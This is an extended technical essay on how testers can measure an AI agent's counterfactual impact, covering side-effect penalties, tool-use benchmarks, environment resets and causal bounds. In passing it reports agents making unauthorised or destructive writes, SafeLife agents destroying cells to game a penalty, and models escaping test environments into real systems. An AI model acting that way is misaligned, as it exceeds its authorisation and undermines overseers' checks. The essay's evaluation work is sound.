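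The auxiliary goals don't have to resemble anything people care about. Turner and colleagues generated them at random, 30 at a time by default, and found that five were enough to keep the agent from jamming the box in the corner. Their explanation is that an action that ruins one goal usually hinders many others. The follow-up, *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), needed only one auxiliary goal in a much larger environment, where learning to pursue random goals would have taken far too much data. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) allowed arbitrary scoring functions in place of Q and adjusted λ during use, with a guarantee on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes.

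The measure counts only changes in the agent's own ability to achieve the chosen goals. If none of those goals involves the file, deleting it has an impact of 0. An agent that finishes its task and ends the episode can no longer pursue any goal, so the penalty equals the whole scale and its impact is 1, the same as if it had destroyed everything it could use.

Krakovna and colleagues show that both measures are cases of one formula,

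Σₓ wₓ f(Vₓ(s′) − Vₓ(s)),

where x ranges over sources of value, Vₓ is how much of each a state offers, wₓ is a weight, and f determines whether gains count. Counting missing files fits the formula too, if each file is a source of value worth 1 while it exists. Testers therefore have a lot of room between a bare count and a full calculation of reachability. For an agent's estimate, a list of concrete items seems the better choice, since a person deciding whether to approve a deletion can do little with an impact of 0.55. The useful part of relative reachability survives if the agent also has to say, for each item, whether somebody could restore it and how long that would take.

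### Comparing with a world left alone

*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduces an environment in which testers measure an agent's impact against a branch where the agent takes no action. It uses the Game of Life, a grid whose cells live or die at each step depending on how many of their neighbours are alive. The agent moves around the grid and earns points for creating patterns in some places and removing them from others. It earns nothing for creating or removing green patterns, and the safety score measures how much it disturbs them. Some levels also contain spawners, which create new yellow cells at random.

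To get the baseline, they advance a copy of the starting state for as many steps as the agent's run lasted, without the agent. Because patterns blink and spawners act at random, a single moment could mislead, so they record the next 1,000 states in each branch and compare averages. For each type of cell α and each position, the density is

ρ_α(position) = the share of the 1,000 states in which that position holds a cell of type α.

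Using 1,000 consecutive states from one run assumes that they vary as much as states drawn from many separate runs. Wainwright and Eckersley consider this assumption reasonable for their small boards.

The distance between the two sets of densities is the earth mover's distance, the least total work needed to turn one arrangement into the other. Moving a cell's worth of density k squares, counted along rows and columns, takes tanh(k/5) units of work, which is 0.20 for one square, 0.76 for five, and close to 1 for long distances. Creating or removing a cell takes 1 unit. If the agent nudges a pattern one square to the side, the measured change is therefore small, whereas a cell-by-cell comparison would count the pattern as removed from one place and created in another. Averaging over time also removes differences that are only in timing, the Game of Life's equivalent of differing timestamps.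 If the agent delays a blinking pattern by one step, the two branches differ at every moment, but their average densities are the same.

In levels without randomness, two no-action runs are identical, so the distance between them is 0. In levels with spawners, two no-action runs differ by about 10% of the average number of random cells. This difference shrinks in proportion to 1/√n as the number of sampled states, n, grows. An agent that never touches the yellow patterns will therefore appear to have disturbed them by about 0.1.

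Wainwright and Eckersley trained small networks, now outdated, to maximise points. On levels where the task was to remove patterns and nothing was random, the agents earned 0.76 of the available score and disturbed the green patterns by 0.27, where 0 means no disturbance. Adding a penalty for differences from the starting state made the results worse on levels with randomness. In one removal task, disturbance of the yellow patterns rose from 0.09, which is indistinguishable from noise, to 0.91, because the agents destroyed new cells to keep the board closer to its starting state.

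SafeLife measures impact in the sense used here, but its agents never had to predict their own impact. Its distance measure also has no obvious equivalent for office software, where moving a file to a nearby folder can be harmless or can break every program that relies on it.

### Comparing the end with the start

The environments closest to an agent's everyday work are benchmarks of tool use, and most of them lack a branch in which the agent takes no action. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) lists what several of them grade. AppWorld, WebArena, OSWorld and AndroidWorld inspect the state after the run, tau2-bench compares the final database with a correct one or applies checks written for the task, and MedAgentBench grades a change to a patient's record from the request the agent sent. All of them rely on the simulated tools working as described, but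 the tools don't always do so.

AppWorld, which Trivedi and colleagues released in 2024, was an early benchmark that tested for changes nobody requested. *ProST* (2025) describes it as a simulation of nine everyday apps, including Gmail, Venmo and Spotify, with 101 database tables and about 100 fictional users. Each of its 750 tasks has tests that check what changed in the database.

Such tests detect only the errors they were written to check for. In *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, Abrich (2026) altered correct solutions to 48 AppWorld tasks. The tests rejected all 168 runs that left out part of the work or changed a value, but they sometimes passed runs that repeated the last call. In one task, the agent has to request money from three coworkers who haven't paid for a dinner. The tests check which database tables changed, that earlier requests are intact,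 and that each new request matches the amount its recipient owes. A fourth request that duplicates the third passes all these checks because the tests don't count the requests.

The 48 tasks came from 16 templates. Repeating the call added no counted change in 11 of them, the tests caught the duplicate in three, and they missed it in two. One extra check per template fixed the gap. Real agents also make this mistake. Abrich found 29 earlier runs that had sent the same payment request twice, although all of them failed for various reasons. He also found that a form checker in WorkArena, a benchmark of office tasks in a web browser, kept its record of unrequested edits in the web page. Submitting the form loaded a new page, and the record usually vanished before the checker read it. The checker passed all 36 valid test runs in which he had filled in an extra field.

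Agent-Diff avoids the first problem by starting from the full state difference. Pysklo and colleagues built copies of Slack, Box, Linear and Google Calendar and wrote 224 tasks for them. Each task has a list of expected changes, and every change in the database must either match that list or involve an ignored field. Any other change reduces the task's score to zero, however much of the work the agent finished. The nine models tested scored between 38 and 88 out of 100 without access to documentation.

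Pysklo and colleagues say that isolating each run and starting it from an identical state ensures that the difference reflects only the agent's actions. Isolation keeps other runs out, but it can't stop something inside the environment from changing by itself. Their copies probably don't change by themselves, since they respond to requests and leave out the notifications and other background activity of the real services. If somebody added the noon job to such an environment, the job's deletions would match nothing on the task's list, and an agent that had done everything right would score zero.

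### Comparing writes with a permission list

SABENCH, the benchmark in *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), compares what the agent did with what the user allowed. Each of its 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks comes with a set A of authorised writes, a write being a successful call that changes stored data or sends something. If W is the set of writes the agent made, its unauthorised writes are

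W \ A,

meaning those in W that are not in A. The set A also includes a few bookkeeping changes that the benchmark always allows.

Agents made unauthorised writes in 15.2% of 2,211 runs across 11 models. They also did so in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal, which a benchmark that checked only the goal would have counted as successes. The rate of unauthorised writes varied widely even between models with similar success rates. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 both met the goal in about 88% of runs, but made unauthorised writes in 23.9% and 7.5% of them, respectively.

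Much of the total comes from 45 deliberately ambiguous tasks. In one, the user asks the agent to forward Alice's email about the Q3 plan, and two emails fit. The agent should ask what the user means, so the authorised set for these tasks is empty and any write counts against the agent. Models wrote something in 38.8% of these runs. On the other 156 tasks, only 4.1% of the runs that met the goal included an unauthorised write. That seems the better figure for how often an agent makes unauthorised writes when the request is clear.

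Because SABENCH reads the record of calls, it catches changes that a state difference misses. If an agent cancels the wrong meeting and then restores it, both writes stay in the record. But a set contains each element only once, so if an agent sends the same authorised reply twice, the formula as written counts nothing as unauthorised. The AppWorld tests missed the same kind of duplicate.

A permission list also doesn't show what would have happened otherwise. SABENCH computes the final state by applying the agent's writes to the starting state, so nothing else can change. Two agents that make the same writes get the same verdict, whether or not those writes made any difference.

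### Comparing calls with a reference run

Kovalenko and Redchych's CAREFUL-Bench extends the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a widely used test of whether models call software functions correctly. In longer conversations, the leaderboard checks the final state and whether the expected results appeared along the way, so a model that deletes a file and recreates it gets the same score as one that never touched it. CAREFUL-Bench replays the model's recorded calls one at a time, along with a correct reference solution, and counts what the model did beyond the reference.

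To learn which calls matter, Kovalenko and Redchych first ran each of the leaderboard's 128 functions from many different states and compared snapshots taken before and after each call. They found that 79 functions only read and 49 write, and they identified which writes have a further effect when repeated. Deleting a file twice is harmless because the second attempt fails, but sending a message twice is not. Each trial measures the impact of one call, so the results could supply correct answers for a test in which an agent predicts what a call will change.

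Counting the extra calls changed the order at the top. On the basic set of conversations, Llama-xLAM-2-8B first scored 77.0 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 71.5. When Kovalenko and Redchych marked as failed every conversation with an unrequested destructive call or a duplicate write, Llama's score fell to 62.5 and Claude's to 69.0. Llama had made 48 of these destructive calls and Claude 17. The ranking of the open models as a whole hardly changed.

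A reference run is a different baseline from inaction, because comparing against it shows what the agent did beyond a competent solution. The setup is still close to what an impact test needs, since the scorer already runs two sequences of calls from the same starting state. With an empty reference, the second sequence would be a no-action branch.

### When before-and-after change equals impact

Let Y₀ be the value of some item in the snapshot, such as the number of files in the folder, and let Y(1) and Y(0) be its values at the horizon in the action and no-action branches. Then

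Y(1) − Y₀ = [Y(1) − Y(0)] + [Y(0) − Y₀].

The left side is the before-and-after change. The first bracket is the agent's impact, and the second is the change that would have happened anyway. For the folder, this gives −19 = −9 + (−10). The change equals the impact exactly when the second bracket is zero, meaning the item would have ended up as it started if the agent had done nothing.

This condition applies only to the no-action branch. Any amount of change is allowed in the action branch, provided the agent set it off, as when its email triggers an automatic reply. The condition can hold for some items and fail for others. For example, the noon job changes the number of files but not who has permission to open the folder.

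Testers can check in one run whether the environment changes on its own. They restore the snapshot, leave the environment alone until the horizon, and compare the result with the snapshot. If nothing they intend to measure has changed and the environment involves no chance, they can use the before-and-after change to measure the effect of any action taken from that snapshot up to that horizon. If chance is involved, one run without changes doesn't prove that the next will have none.

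As an example of how the comparisons can give different results, suppose the folder's owner had authorised the agent to delete the 6 temporary files and 5 old drafts. The agent deleted those 11 files and 4 others, using one call per file. A reference solution would have deleted only the 11.

| What testers compare | Example | Result at 13:00 |
|---|---|---|
| End with start | Agent-Diff | 19 files missing |
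| Agent's writes with a permission list | SABENCH | 4 unauthorised deletions |
| Agent's calls with a reference run | CAREFUL-Bench | 4 extra deletions |
| End with a world left alone | SafeLife | 9 files missing |

Only the last result is the agent's counterfactual impact. The benchmarks in the other rows were built to grade an agent's work, and their methods are adequate for that in environments where nothing changes unless the agent acts. In such an environment, an agent can estimate its impact correctly just by listing its own changes. Testers who want to reuse these benchmarks to score impact estimates would need to add scheduled jobs, incoming mail or other users, and run the no-action branch to find out what those change without the agent.

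### Impact, authorisation and harm

The 9 files that make up the impact include 5 drafts that the owner asked to have deleted and 4 files deleted without authorisation. An unauthorised deletion doesn't always count towards the impact. For example, deleting a temporary file without permission would have had no impact at 13:00.

The number of unauthorised changes doesn't measure harm. Of the 4 files that the agent had no permission to delete, 3 might have copies elsewhere while the fourth was the only signed version of a contract. An authorised deletion can do harm if the owner forgot that one of the drafts contained notes they still needed. An unauthorised change can also do good, such as when an agent blocks a fraudulent payment that nobody had asked it to look at. *Task Success Is Not Enough* says that SABENCH measures whether agents comply with their authorisation, not how severe the consequences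 are.

All three depend on choices, but of different kinds. For impact, testers choose a baseline, a horizon and the items to record, and the two branches then determine the answer. For authorisation, someone has to decide where permission ends. Three reviewers reached a clear majority on 78 writes, agreeing with SABENCH's verdict on 72 of them, and reached no majority on some others. If only writes that reach someone outside the organisation count as violations, the overall violation rate falls from 15.2% to 7.6%.

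Measuring harm requires someone to decide what is bad and for whom. Kovalenko and Redchych asked two people and two language models which of the 49 writing functions were destructive, meaning that the effect can't be undone or reaches other people. All four agreed on 38. They disagreed about whether overwriting a file amounts to deleting its contents and whether removing an empty directory matters. Claude Haiku 5.5 made 70 unrequested destructive calls under one annotator's answers and 201 under the final list, which included every function that any of the four had called destructive. The evaluated models' rankings on the original score and the stricter one correlated at 0.99 or above whichever list was used.

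It makes sense to ask an agent to estimate its impact separately from whether it had permission and whether anyone will mind. Testers can check an estimate such as "nine fewer files at 13:00" by comparing two runs. If they instead ask "How much damage will this do?", a wrong answer might mean that the agent misjudged what would happen to the files, or that it predicted this correctly but disagreed with the testers about what the files were worth.

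## Restoring the same starting point

If a file, a running program or a clock carries something over from the first branch into the second, the subtraction counts it as part of the agent's impact. The resulting number of files will still look normal, so testers have to check the reset itself.

### One comparison, step by step

In the folder example, the testers could proceed like this:

1. At 11:00 the agent requests the deletion of 15 files. The program that normally carries out its requests holds this one.
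2. The agent gives its impact estimate, "9 fewer files at 13:00 than if I do nothing", and the testers store it outside the environment.
3. They take a snapshot.
4. They carry out the held request, keep the agent idle, and let the environment run until its clock reads 13:00.
5. They list the 81 remaining files and store the list outside the environment, since the next step would erase anything inside it.
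6. They restore the snapshot and check that the files, the time and the running programs match what they saved.
7. They drop the request, tell the agent only that time has passed, and run the environment to 13:00 again.
8. They list the 90 remaining files and compare the two lists.

The testers take the snapshot after the agent gives its estimate, so the agent's history includes the question and its answer in both branches. If the testers asked only in the action branch, the branches would differ by that conversation as well as by the deletion. Holding the request also avoids asking the model for the action again, when it might choose a different one.

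### What has to go back

Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, write an agent's state at round r as

Sᵣ = (G, Cᵣ, Mᵣ, Toolsᵣ, Eᵣ),

where G is the user's goal, C the conversation so far, M the agent's memory and any documents it has retrieved, Tools the tools it can use, and E the environment, including files, databases and the time. Giving the agent the same prompt twice fixes G and perhaps C. Restoring the files fixes one part of E. A full reset has to cover a good deal more:

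| What to restore | What can happen if it carries over from the action branch |
|---|---|
| Files | The 15 deleted files are still missing |
| Process memory | Programs keep using lists and settings from the first branch |
| Databases | Old records remain, or new ones get different ID numbers |
| Clock | It is already afternoon, so the noon job doesn't run |
| Caches | A program reuses an answer it saved in the first branch |
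| Network sessions | A login has expired, or a server is waiting for a later message |
| Random seeds | Chance events come out differently |
| The agent's context and memory | The agent's notes already list the files as deleted |

The clock is easy to get wrong. Restoring a virtual machine (a complete computer imitated in software) can set its clock back to 11:00, but a program that synchronises the clock with the internet may move it forward to the real time moments later. If the real time is 13:05, the noon job won't run until the next day. Two hours later the no-action branch still has 100 files, so the testers measure an impact of 81 − 100 = −19 instead of −9. The environment therefore needs its own clock, which also saves the testers from waiting two hours for each branch.

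Many databases number new records with a counter that keeps its new value when the database rolls back a change. An invoice with the same contents can then be number 1041 in the first branch and 1042 in the second. A comparison that matches records by their keys, as Agent-Diff does, would report one invoice missing and another added.

The agent's memory may be stored outside the environment. The program that calls the model usually holds the conversation, and long-term notes may sit in a separate service, so restoring the machine that runs the agent's commands resets neither. Hydari and Iqbal recommend freezing or replaying everything in the model's input, including retrieved documents, memory, policies and the list of tools. Restoring the random seeds gives both branches the same random draws.

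### Files and processes out of step

Restoring files without the running programs that use them can be worse than an obvious failure, because the environment keeps working despite the mismatch. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes how this mismatch can occur in both directions. If only the files are restored, a running program still has in memory file contents that are no longer on the disk. If only the program is restored, it works with files that have changed since the point it was restored to. SWE-agent and OpenHands, two systems for running coding agents, reset their files with the version-control program Git, which doesn't restore running processes.

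Suppose the noon job is a program that keeps a list in memory of the temporary files it has to delete, and crosses off each file once it is gone. By the end of the action branch the list is empty. The testers then try to reset the environment in three ways:

| What they restore | Files at 13:00 in the no-action branch | Measured difference |
|---|---|---|
| Files and process memory | 90 | −9 |
| Files only | 100 | −19 |
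| Process memory only | 81 | 0 |

Restoring only the files brings back the 10 temporary files but leaves the job's list empty, so the job deletes nothing. If only the memory is restored, the job looks for 10 files that no longer exist. The folder then stays as the action branch left it, so the agent's impact seems to have disappeared.

DeltaBox is a sandbox, an isolated space for running an agent's commands, that saves files and process memory as a pair. To save the files, it freezes the storage layer the agent has been writing to and adds an empty layer on top for later changes. It restores them by switching back to the earlier stack of layers. To save the memory, it makes a frozen copy of the running process, which shares memory with the original until one of them changes something. It restores the process by making a new working copy from the frozen one. DeltaBox saves both between the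 agent's actions, when no file is half-written, and after a restore the agent can't act until both are back.

This is fast because little changes from one step to the next. In the coding tasks that Dong and colleagues studied, an average step altered 12.2% of the process memory and about 0.005% of the file data. DeltaBox took 10.83 milliseconds to save a checkpoint, and did so while the agent was waiting for its language model. Restoring one took 1.86 milliseconds on average, or 9.29 if the frozen copy was no longer in memory and DeltaBox had to rebuild the process from a stored image. E2B, which snapshots a whole virtual machine, took 1,072 milliseconds to save and 425 to restore. CubeSandbox, which does the same, took 840 to save and 644 to restore. Copying the files back, restarting the agent and rerunning all its earlier commands took 14.2 seconds.

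If testers score 1,000 actions and need four restores for each, restoring will take about 7 seconds in total at DeltaBox's speed, 28 minutes at E2B's, and nearly 16 hours if they replay the commands.

DeltaBox also restores less than a whole machine. Its branches run inside one virtual machine and share the core of the operating system, the program that handles network traffic, and all files outside the task's own folder. A restore doesn't reset any of these. That is probably fine for a coding task, but an office test with a mail server and a calendar running beside the agent would usually need a snapshot of the whole machine, even though restoring one takes about half a second.

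Testers can avoid rolling the environment back between runs by starting both branches from the same snapshot and running them side by side. A faulty restore then can't carry changes from one branch into the other, though the branches can still affect each other through anything they share. DeltaBox can start up to 64 copies this way, taking 0.55 to 5.1 milliseconds for each.

Measurements can also leave traces. Running a project's tests, for example, creates caches and temporary files. Dong and colleagues save the state before a test, keep the result and then restore the saved state, which removes these files. Testers who open every file at 13:00 to compare contents should likewise use a copy that they are about to discard.

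### What a reset cannot reach

Restoring a snapshot resets only the systems it includes. If it includes the agent's "sent" folder but not a manager's inbox, an email the agent sent disappears from the folder but stays in the inbox, so the manager may already have read the email when the no-action branch runs.

Engineers who build systems that recover from crashes call this the output commit problem. Such a system may have to return to an earlier state, but it can't take back what it has already sent to the outside world, such as banknotes from a cash machine. So it has to hold each output until no crash could force it back to a point before the output was sent. In an impact test, the testers know from the start that they will go back, so there is no safe moment to send the email.

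Restoring a saved state doesn't undo permissions or promises either. *When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?* (Zheng, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent buying one laptop for a school. The agent saves its state, gets the school's approval, authorises payment to one supplier, and then restores the saved state to look at a second supplier. The restored workspace contains no record of the approval or the payment, so the agent may ask for approval again or order another laptop from the second supplier. If testers treated the restored state as their no-action branch, their records would show no purchase even though the first supplier was preparing the order.

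DeltaBox doesn't solve this problem, because it keeps network connections working through a restore but undoes nothing at the other end. Dong and colleagues note that it can repeat a harmless request, such as downloading a package, but that handling a change to a remote database requires support from the remote service. The service might hold the change until someone confirms it, or carry out a second action to compensate for the first. Compensation is a poor substitute for a reset in an impact test, because a payment followed by a refund leaves two entries on an account where inaction would have left none.

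The most thorough way to handle an outside service is to replace it with a mock, a stand-in that runs inside the boundary so that its data is reset with everything else. Agent-Diff does this with copies of Slack and Google Calendar. The agent can send any message, and the difference between the branches will include the message and whatever the mock does in response. However, a good mock takes work to build, and the measured impact is the impact in a world with the mock instead of the real service.

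Recording the real service's answers and replaying them takes less work. This works well for information the agent can't influence, such as an exchange rate, since both branches should get the same answer. It fails when the answer ought to depend on what the agent did. If the testers record "1 unread message" after the agent has sent an email and replay that answer in the no-action branch, part of the agent's impact won't show up in the comparison. Replaying also fails when a branch makes a request that wasn't made during recording, because there is no answer to replay.

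The remaining option is to block the call, so that the email isn't sent, and leave its effects out of the score. The testers should also tell the agent about the exclusion before it makes its estimate: "Count changes to the files and the calendar, but not what anyone does after reading your email." Otherwise an agent will lose points for correctly predicting the manager's reaction.

All of this assumes that the agent's effects stay inside the test environment. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their models had got out of test environments and into other organisations' real systems, as Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes. A reset doesn't undo effects like these, and the comparison misses them.

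### The agent may not repeat itself

Even after a perfect reset of the environment, the agent may act differently the second time. In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave an agent simulated outside services, including a bank that recognises a repeated payment by its reference number. After the agent completed an action, they restored it to a point before the action, while the services kept their records. In all 10 trials, the agent made a new request that the service accepted as separate. None of the 10 runs without a restore produced a duplicate.

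Each payment is supposed to have a new reference number, so this is better evidence of changes in the details of requests than of changes in the agent's plans. But a change in the details is enough to break a replay that looks up recorded answers by the exact text of the request. A more tolerant lookup would match payments by recipient and amount and ignore reference numbers and timestamps.

Some of the variation is deliberate. A language model scores each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) and usually picks among the likely ones at random. A setting called temperature controls how random this choice is, and at temperature 0 the model always takes the token with the highest score. Even at temperature 0, the same input often gives different outputs.

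Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, traces this to rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total:

(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1.

In the first sum, the 0.1 is rounded away because it is so small compared with 10²⁰. A server running a language model processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the batch size affects the order in which the server adds numbers. Since the batch size depends on how busy the server is, the same prompt can produce very slightly different token scores at different times of day. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that these differences matter when the two best tokens have almost the same score, because either one can then rank first. Once one token differs, the rest of the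 text can too, and Hydari and Iqbal describe how this can lead to a different search or a different edit to a file.

*The Unseen Variable* reports that Thinking Machines Lab sampled 1,000 completions of the same prompt from one Qwen model at temperature 0 and got 80 distinct results. With software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 were identical.

Testers who run a model on their own machines can use this remedy. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a version for SGLang, a program for running language models. This version slows the model by 34% on average, compared with 61.5% for the original. It accepts a random seed for each request, so outputs can be repeatable at higher temperatures. Hydari and Iqbal point out that setting a seed usually can't remove the variation in a commercial service,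 because the customer doesn't control the batches.

How much noise the model adds depends on what the agent does after the action. If the agent stays idle in both branches, its model makes no decisions after the snapshot and can't add noise, though language models playing colleagues or customers in the environment still can. If the agent replans, making the model's outputs repeatable helps only partly. Repeatability guarantees the same output only for the same input, and the inputs differ as soon as the agent sees that the files are gone in one branch and present in the other.

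### Two runs without the action

Before scoring anything, testers should run the no-action branch twice from the same snapshot and compare the results. The agent did nothing in either run, so any difference between them is noise, which testers would mistake for impact when comparing the action and no-action branches.

Suppose the folder also receives reports from a live news feed, and the testers forgot about it:

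| Run | Original files left at 13:00 | Reports from the feed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No action, first copy | 90 | 2 | 92 |
| No action, second copy | 90 | 5 | 95 |
| Action | 81 | 4 | 85 |

The testers will measure an impact of −7 or −10, depending on which no-action copy they use. An agent that correctly estimated 9 fewer files will be marked wrong either way. The testers can catch the problem before scoring because the two no-action copies differ by 3. If they record the feed and replay the same 2 reports in every run, the totals become 92, 92 and 83, and the measured impact is −9 again.

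Testers should compare the full lists of files, not just the totals, because two copies with 92 files each might contain different reports. When they can't remove the cause of a difference, they can leave the affected items out of the comparison or run each branch many times and compare averages. They should leave out as little as possible. Leaving out only the reports gives the right answer of −9, but leaving out the whole folder would remove the impact along with the noise.

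The check can also miss a faulty reset if both copies have the same fault. Suppose the testers make two no-action runs in the afternoon, and the restore fails to set the clock back. The noon job runs in neither copy, so both end with 100 files and the check passes. It helps to let one copy continue straight from the snapshot, without a restore. That copy would run the noon job and end with 90 files, and the difference would reveal the fault.

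Two idle runs also don't show whether a restore can undo what the agent does. If the 15 files were on a shared drive that the snapshot didn't cover, the two runs would still match, because nobody had deleted anything yet. In a third no-action run after the action branch, the files would be missing. A sensible order is therefore one no-action run without a restore, a second after a restore, then the action branch, then a third no-action run. Both branches that testers score should have gone through a restore, as in Canale and Soulis's test.

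Rare events are harder to detect. If something happens in 10% of runs, such as a backup starting early, two copies will match on it 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). The testers would need 29 copies to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one differ from the others. In a test of 1,000 actions, with one pair of branches for each, the event would occur in only one of the two branches about 180 times.

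## What reruns reveal when chance plays a part

A careful reset removes the variation caused by faults in the test. The environment should keep some chance, though, because a real colleague doesn't always answer an email. Suppose an agent can send a colleague a reminder at 11:00 about an overdue report, and the outcome is whether the report arrives by 17:00. The testers restore the snapshot many times and run each branch with fresh random draws. The report arrives in 60% of the runs with the reminder and 40% of the runs without it.

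The average effect of the reminder is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, and with enough reruns the testers can measure it as precisely as they like. But the agent might say, "The report arrived because I sent the reminder." No number of independent reruns can settle this claim, because it is about the single-run effect, the difference the reminder made in one particular run with every chance event held fixed.

### The range that two success rates allow

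Each run is one of four kinds. The report arrives either way (with probability a), only with the reminder (b), only without it (c), or not at all (d). The reruns show that

a + b = 0.6 and a + c = 0.4, so b − c = 0.2.

Since c can't be negative, b is at least 0.2. Since a can't be negative, b is at most 0.6. Every value in between fits the same two success rates:

| How the outcomes pair up | Either way | Only with reminder | Only without | Not at all |
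|---|---|---|---|---|
| The reminder never hurts | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.40 |
| The branches are independent | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| The reminder always matters | 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 |

In the bottom row, the reminder changes the outcome of every run, and in 40% of runs it prevents a report that would otherwise have arrived. This could happen if a colleague forgets the report on some days unless reminded, and on other days is about to finish it when the reminder interrupts.

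Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, give the general bounds. If p₁ is the success rate with the action and p₀ the rate without it, then

max(0, p₁ − p₀) ≤ b ≤ min(p₁, 1 − p₀).

They show that these bounds are sharp, meaning that nobody can narrow them without a further assumption. One such assumption is monotonicity, which here means that the reminder never stops a report from arriving. If so, c = 0 and b is exactly 0.2. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) narrows the bounds by ruling out some of the possible pairings. More data improves only the estimates of p₁ and p₀. *General sample size analysis for probabilities of causation* (2026) analyses how large a sample these estimates need, but even an infinite sample would leave b anywhere between 0.2 and 0.6.

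The agent's claim concerns only runs in which it sent the reminder and the report arrived. The reminder made the difference in a fraction b/0.6 of those runs, which could be anywhere from a third to all of them. Tian and Pearl discuss a legal version of this problem. Courts have often held someone responsible for an injury if exposure more than doubled its rate, because exposure then made the difference in more than half of the cases. The reminder multiplies the success rate by only 1.5, so the claim that it "more likely than not" made the difference could be true or false.

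The range for b is widest when both success rates are near 0.5. When the rates are 0.95 and 0.05, b lies between 0.90 and 0.95. For the deleted files, b has a single value because chance plays no part.

A change with an average effect of zero can still help some individuals and hurt others. If the report arrives half the time with or without the reminder, the reminder may do nothing, or it may cause the report to arrive in half the runs and prevent it from arriving in the other half. *What's the Harm?* (2022) argues that an average effect of zero doesn't show that a change is harmless, and derives sharp bounds on the share of individuals it hurts. These bounds use what is known about each individual beforehand, which can narrow them considerably.

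Suppose the testers' snapshots are of two equally common kinds. When the colleague is busy with something else, the success rates are 0.9 with the reminder and 0.1 without. When the colleague is already writing the report, they are 0.3 and 0.7. The overall rates are still 0.6 and 0.4, but b is now between 0.8 and 0.9 in the first group and between 0 and 0.3 in the second, so overall it is between 0.4 and 0.6. The reminder must also prevent the report in at least 20% of all runs, whereas the overall rates alone were consistent with it never doing so. Testers can divide the cases more finely than a medical researcher could, because they can rerun every snapshot separately and learn both success rates for each.

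### Writing the outcome as a function

To say what would have happened in the same run, the testers need to specify what "the same run" keeps fixed. A structural causal model does this by writing the outcome as

Y = f(s, a, u),

where s is the state in the snapshot, a is the action, and u is the noise, which covers everything else that affects the outcome and that the agent can't influence. The function f contains no chance of its own. The single-run effect is f(s, act, u) − f(s, do nothing, u), and the average effect is the mean of this difference over all values of u.

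*Woulda, Coulda, Shoulda* (Buesing, Weber and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the idea with Alice, who took a job at one of two companies and wonders how the other job would have turned out. Here u includes the working conditions at both companies, which were the same whichever offer she accepted. If she knows only how likely each job was to go well, she can't work out how the other job would have gone under the conditions that actually held. Her experience at the company she joined and a friend's account of the other give her evidence about u.

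Buesing and colleagues show that any environment of the standard kind in reinforcement learning can take this form. The difficulty is that it can usually take many such forms. Suppose two simulators of the overdue report each draw one number u, spread evenly between 0 and 1:

| | Report arrives with the reminder if | Report arrives without it if |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator A | u < 0.6 | u < 0.4 |
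| Simulator B | u < 0.6 | u ≥ 0.6 |

Both simulators give success rates of 0.6 with the reminder and 0.4 without it. If the testers use the same u in both branches, they can observe the single-run effect directly. At u = 0.3, the report arrives either way in simulator A, so the reminder made no difference. In simulator B, it arrives only with the reminder. Over many runs, b is 0.2 in A and 0.6 in B. Using the same u therefore gives the exact effect in the simulator, but that result may not hold for the colleague.

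### The Gumbel-max construction

The problem gets worse when there are more than two outcomes, as Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, demonstrate with four possible next states:

| Next state | Probability after the action taken | Probability after the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
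| 4 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

A common way to program this is to cut the range from 0 to 1 into four intervals, one for each state, and see where u falls. Suppose the run reached state 2, so u was between 0.25 and 0.5. If the program lists the states in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, then under the alternative u falls in state 3's interval. If it lists state 4 before state 3, the same u falls in state 4's interval, so the counterfactual outcome depends on the order in which the code lists the states.

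The first answer is also strange, because the alternative made state 3 less likely and left state 2 as likely as before. Oberst and Sontag rule out such cases with a condition they call counterfactual stability. Under this condition, the outcome may switch from one state to another only if the alternative multiplies the new state's probability by a larger factor than the old one's. The factor is 1 for state 2, 0.83 for state 3 and 2.5 for state 4, so a run that reached state 2 can only stay there or move to state 4.

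The Gumbel-max construction satisfies this condition. For each state i, the program draws a number vᵢ evenly between 0 and 1, converts it to gᵢ = −log(−log vᵢ), and picks the state with the highest value of

log pᵢ + gᵢ.

This reproduces the probabilities pᵢ exactly. To find the counterfactual, the program keeps every gᵢ and replaces the original probabilities with the alternative's. In the example, the run stays in state 2 with probability 0.77 and moves to state 4 with probability 0.23.

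Gumbel-max is simpler than a list of intervals, but it is still an assumption, and Oberst and Sontag say that no data can distinguish it from other mechanisms with the same probabilities. It also isn't neutral, because it satisfies counterfactual stability, which they prove implies monotonicity when there are only two outcomes. If one Gumbel-max draw decided whether the report arrives, b would be 0.2, the lowest value the success rates allow, and the reminder could never do harm.

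A plausible model of the noise also can't correct errors in the rest of the model. Oberst and Sontag fitted a model to 1,000 simulated sepsis patients, deliberately leaving blood sugar out of the data. They used Gumbel-max to estimate how each patient would have fared under a different treatment policy. About 10% of the patients had died but, according to the model, would probably have lived under the new policy. When the researchers examined one of these patients, they found that the new policy would have stopped treatment while the patient's blood sugar was dangerously low. The single-run predictions were wrong, but they led the researchers to the error, which the average results had hidden.

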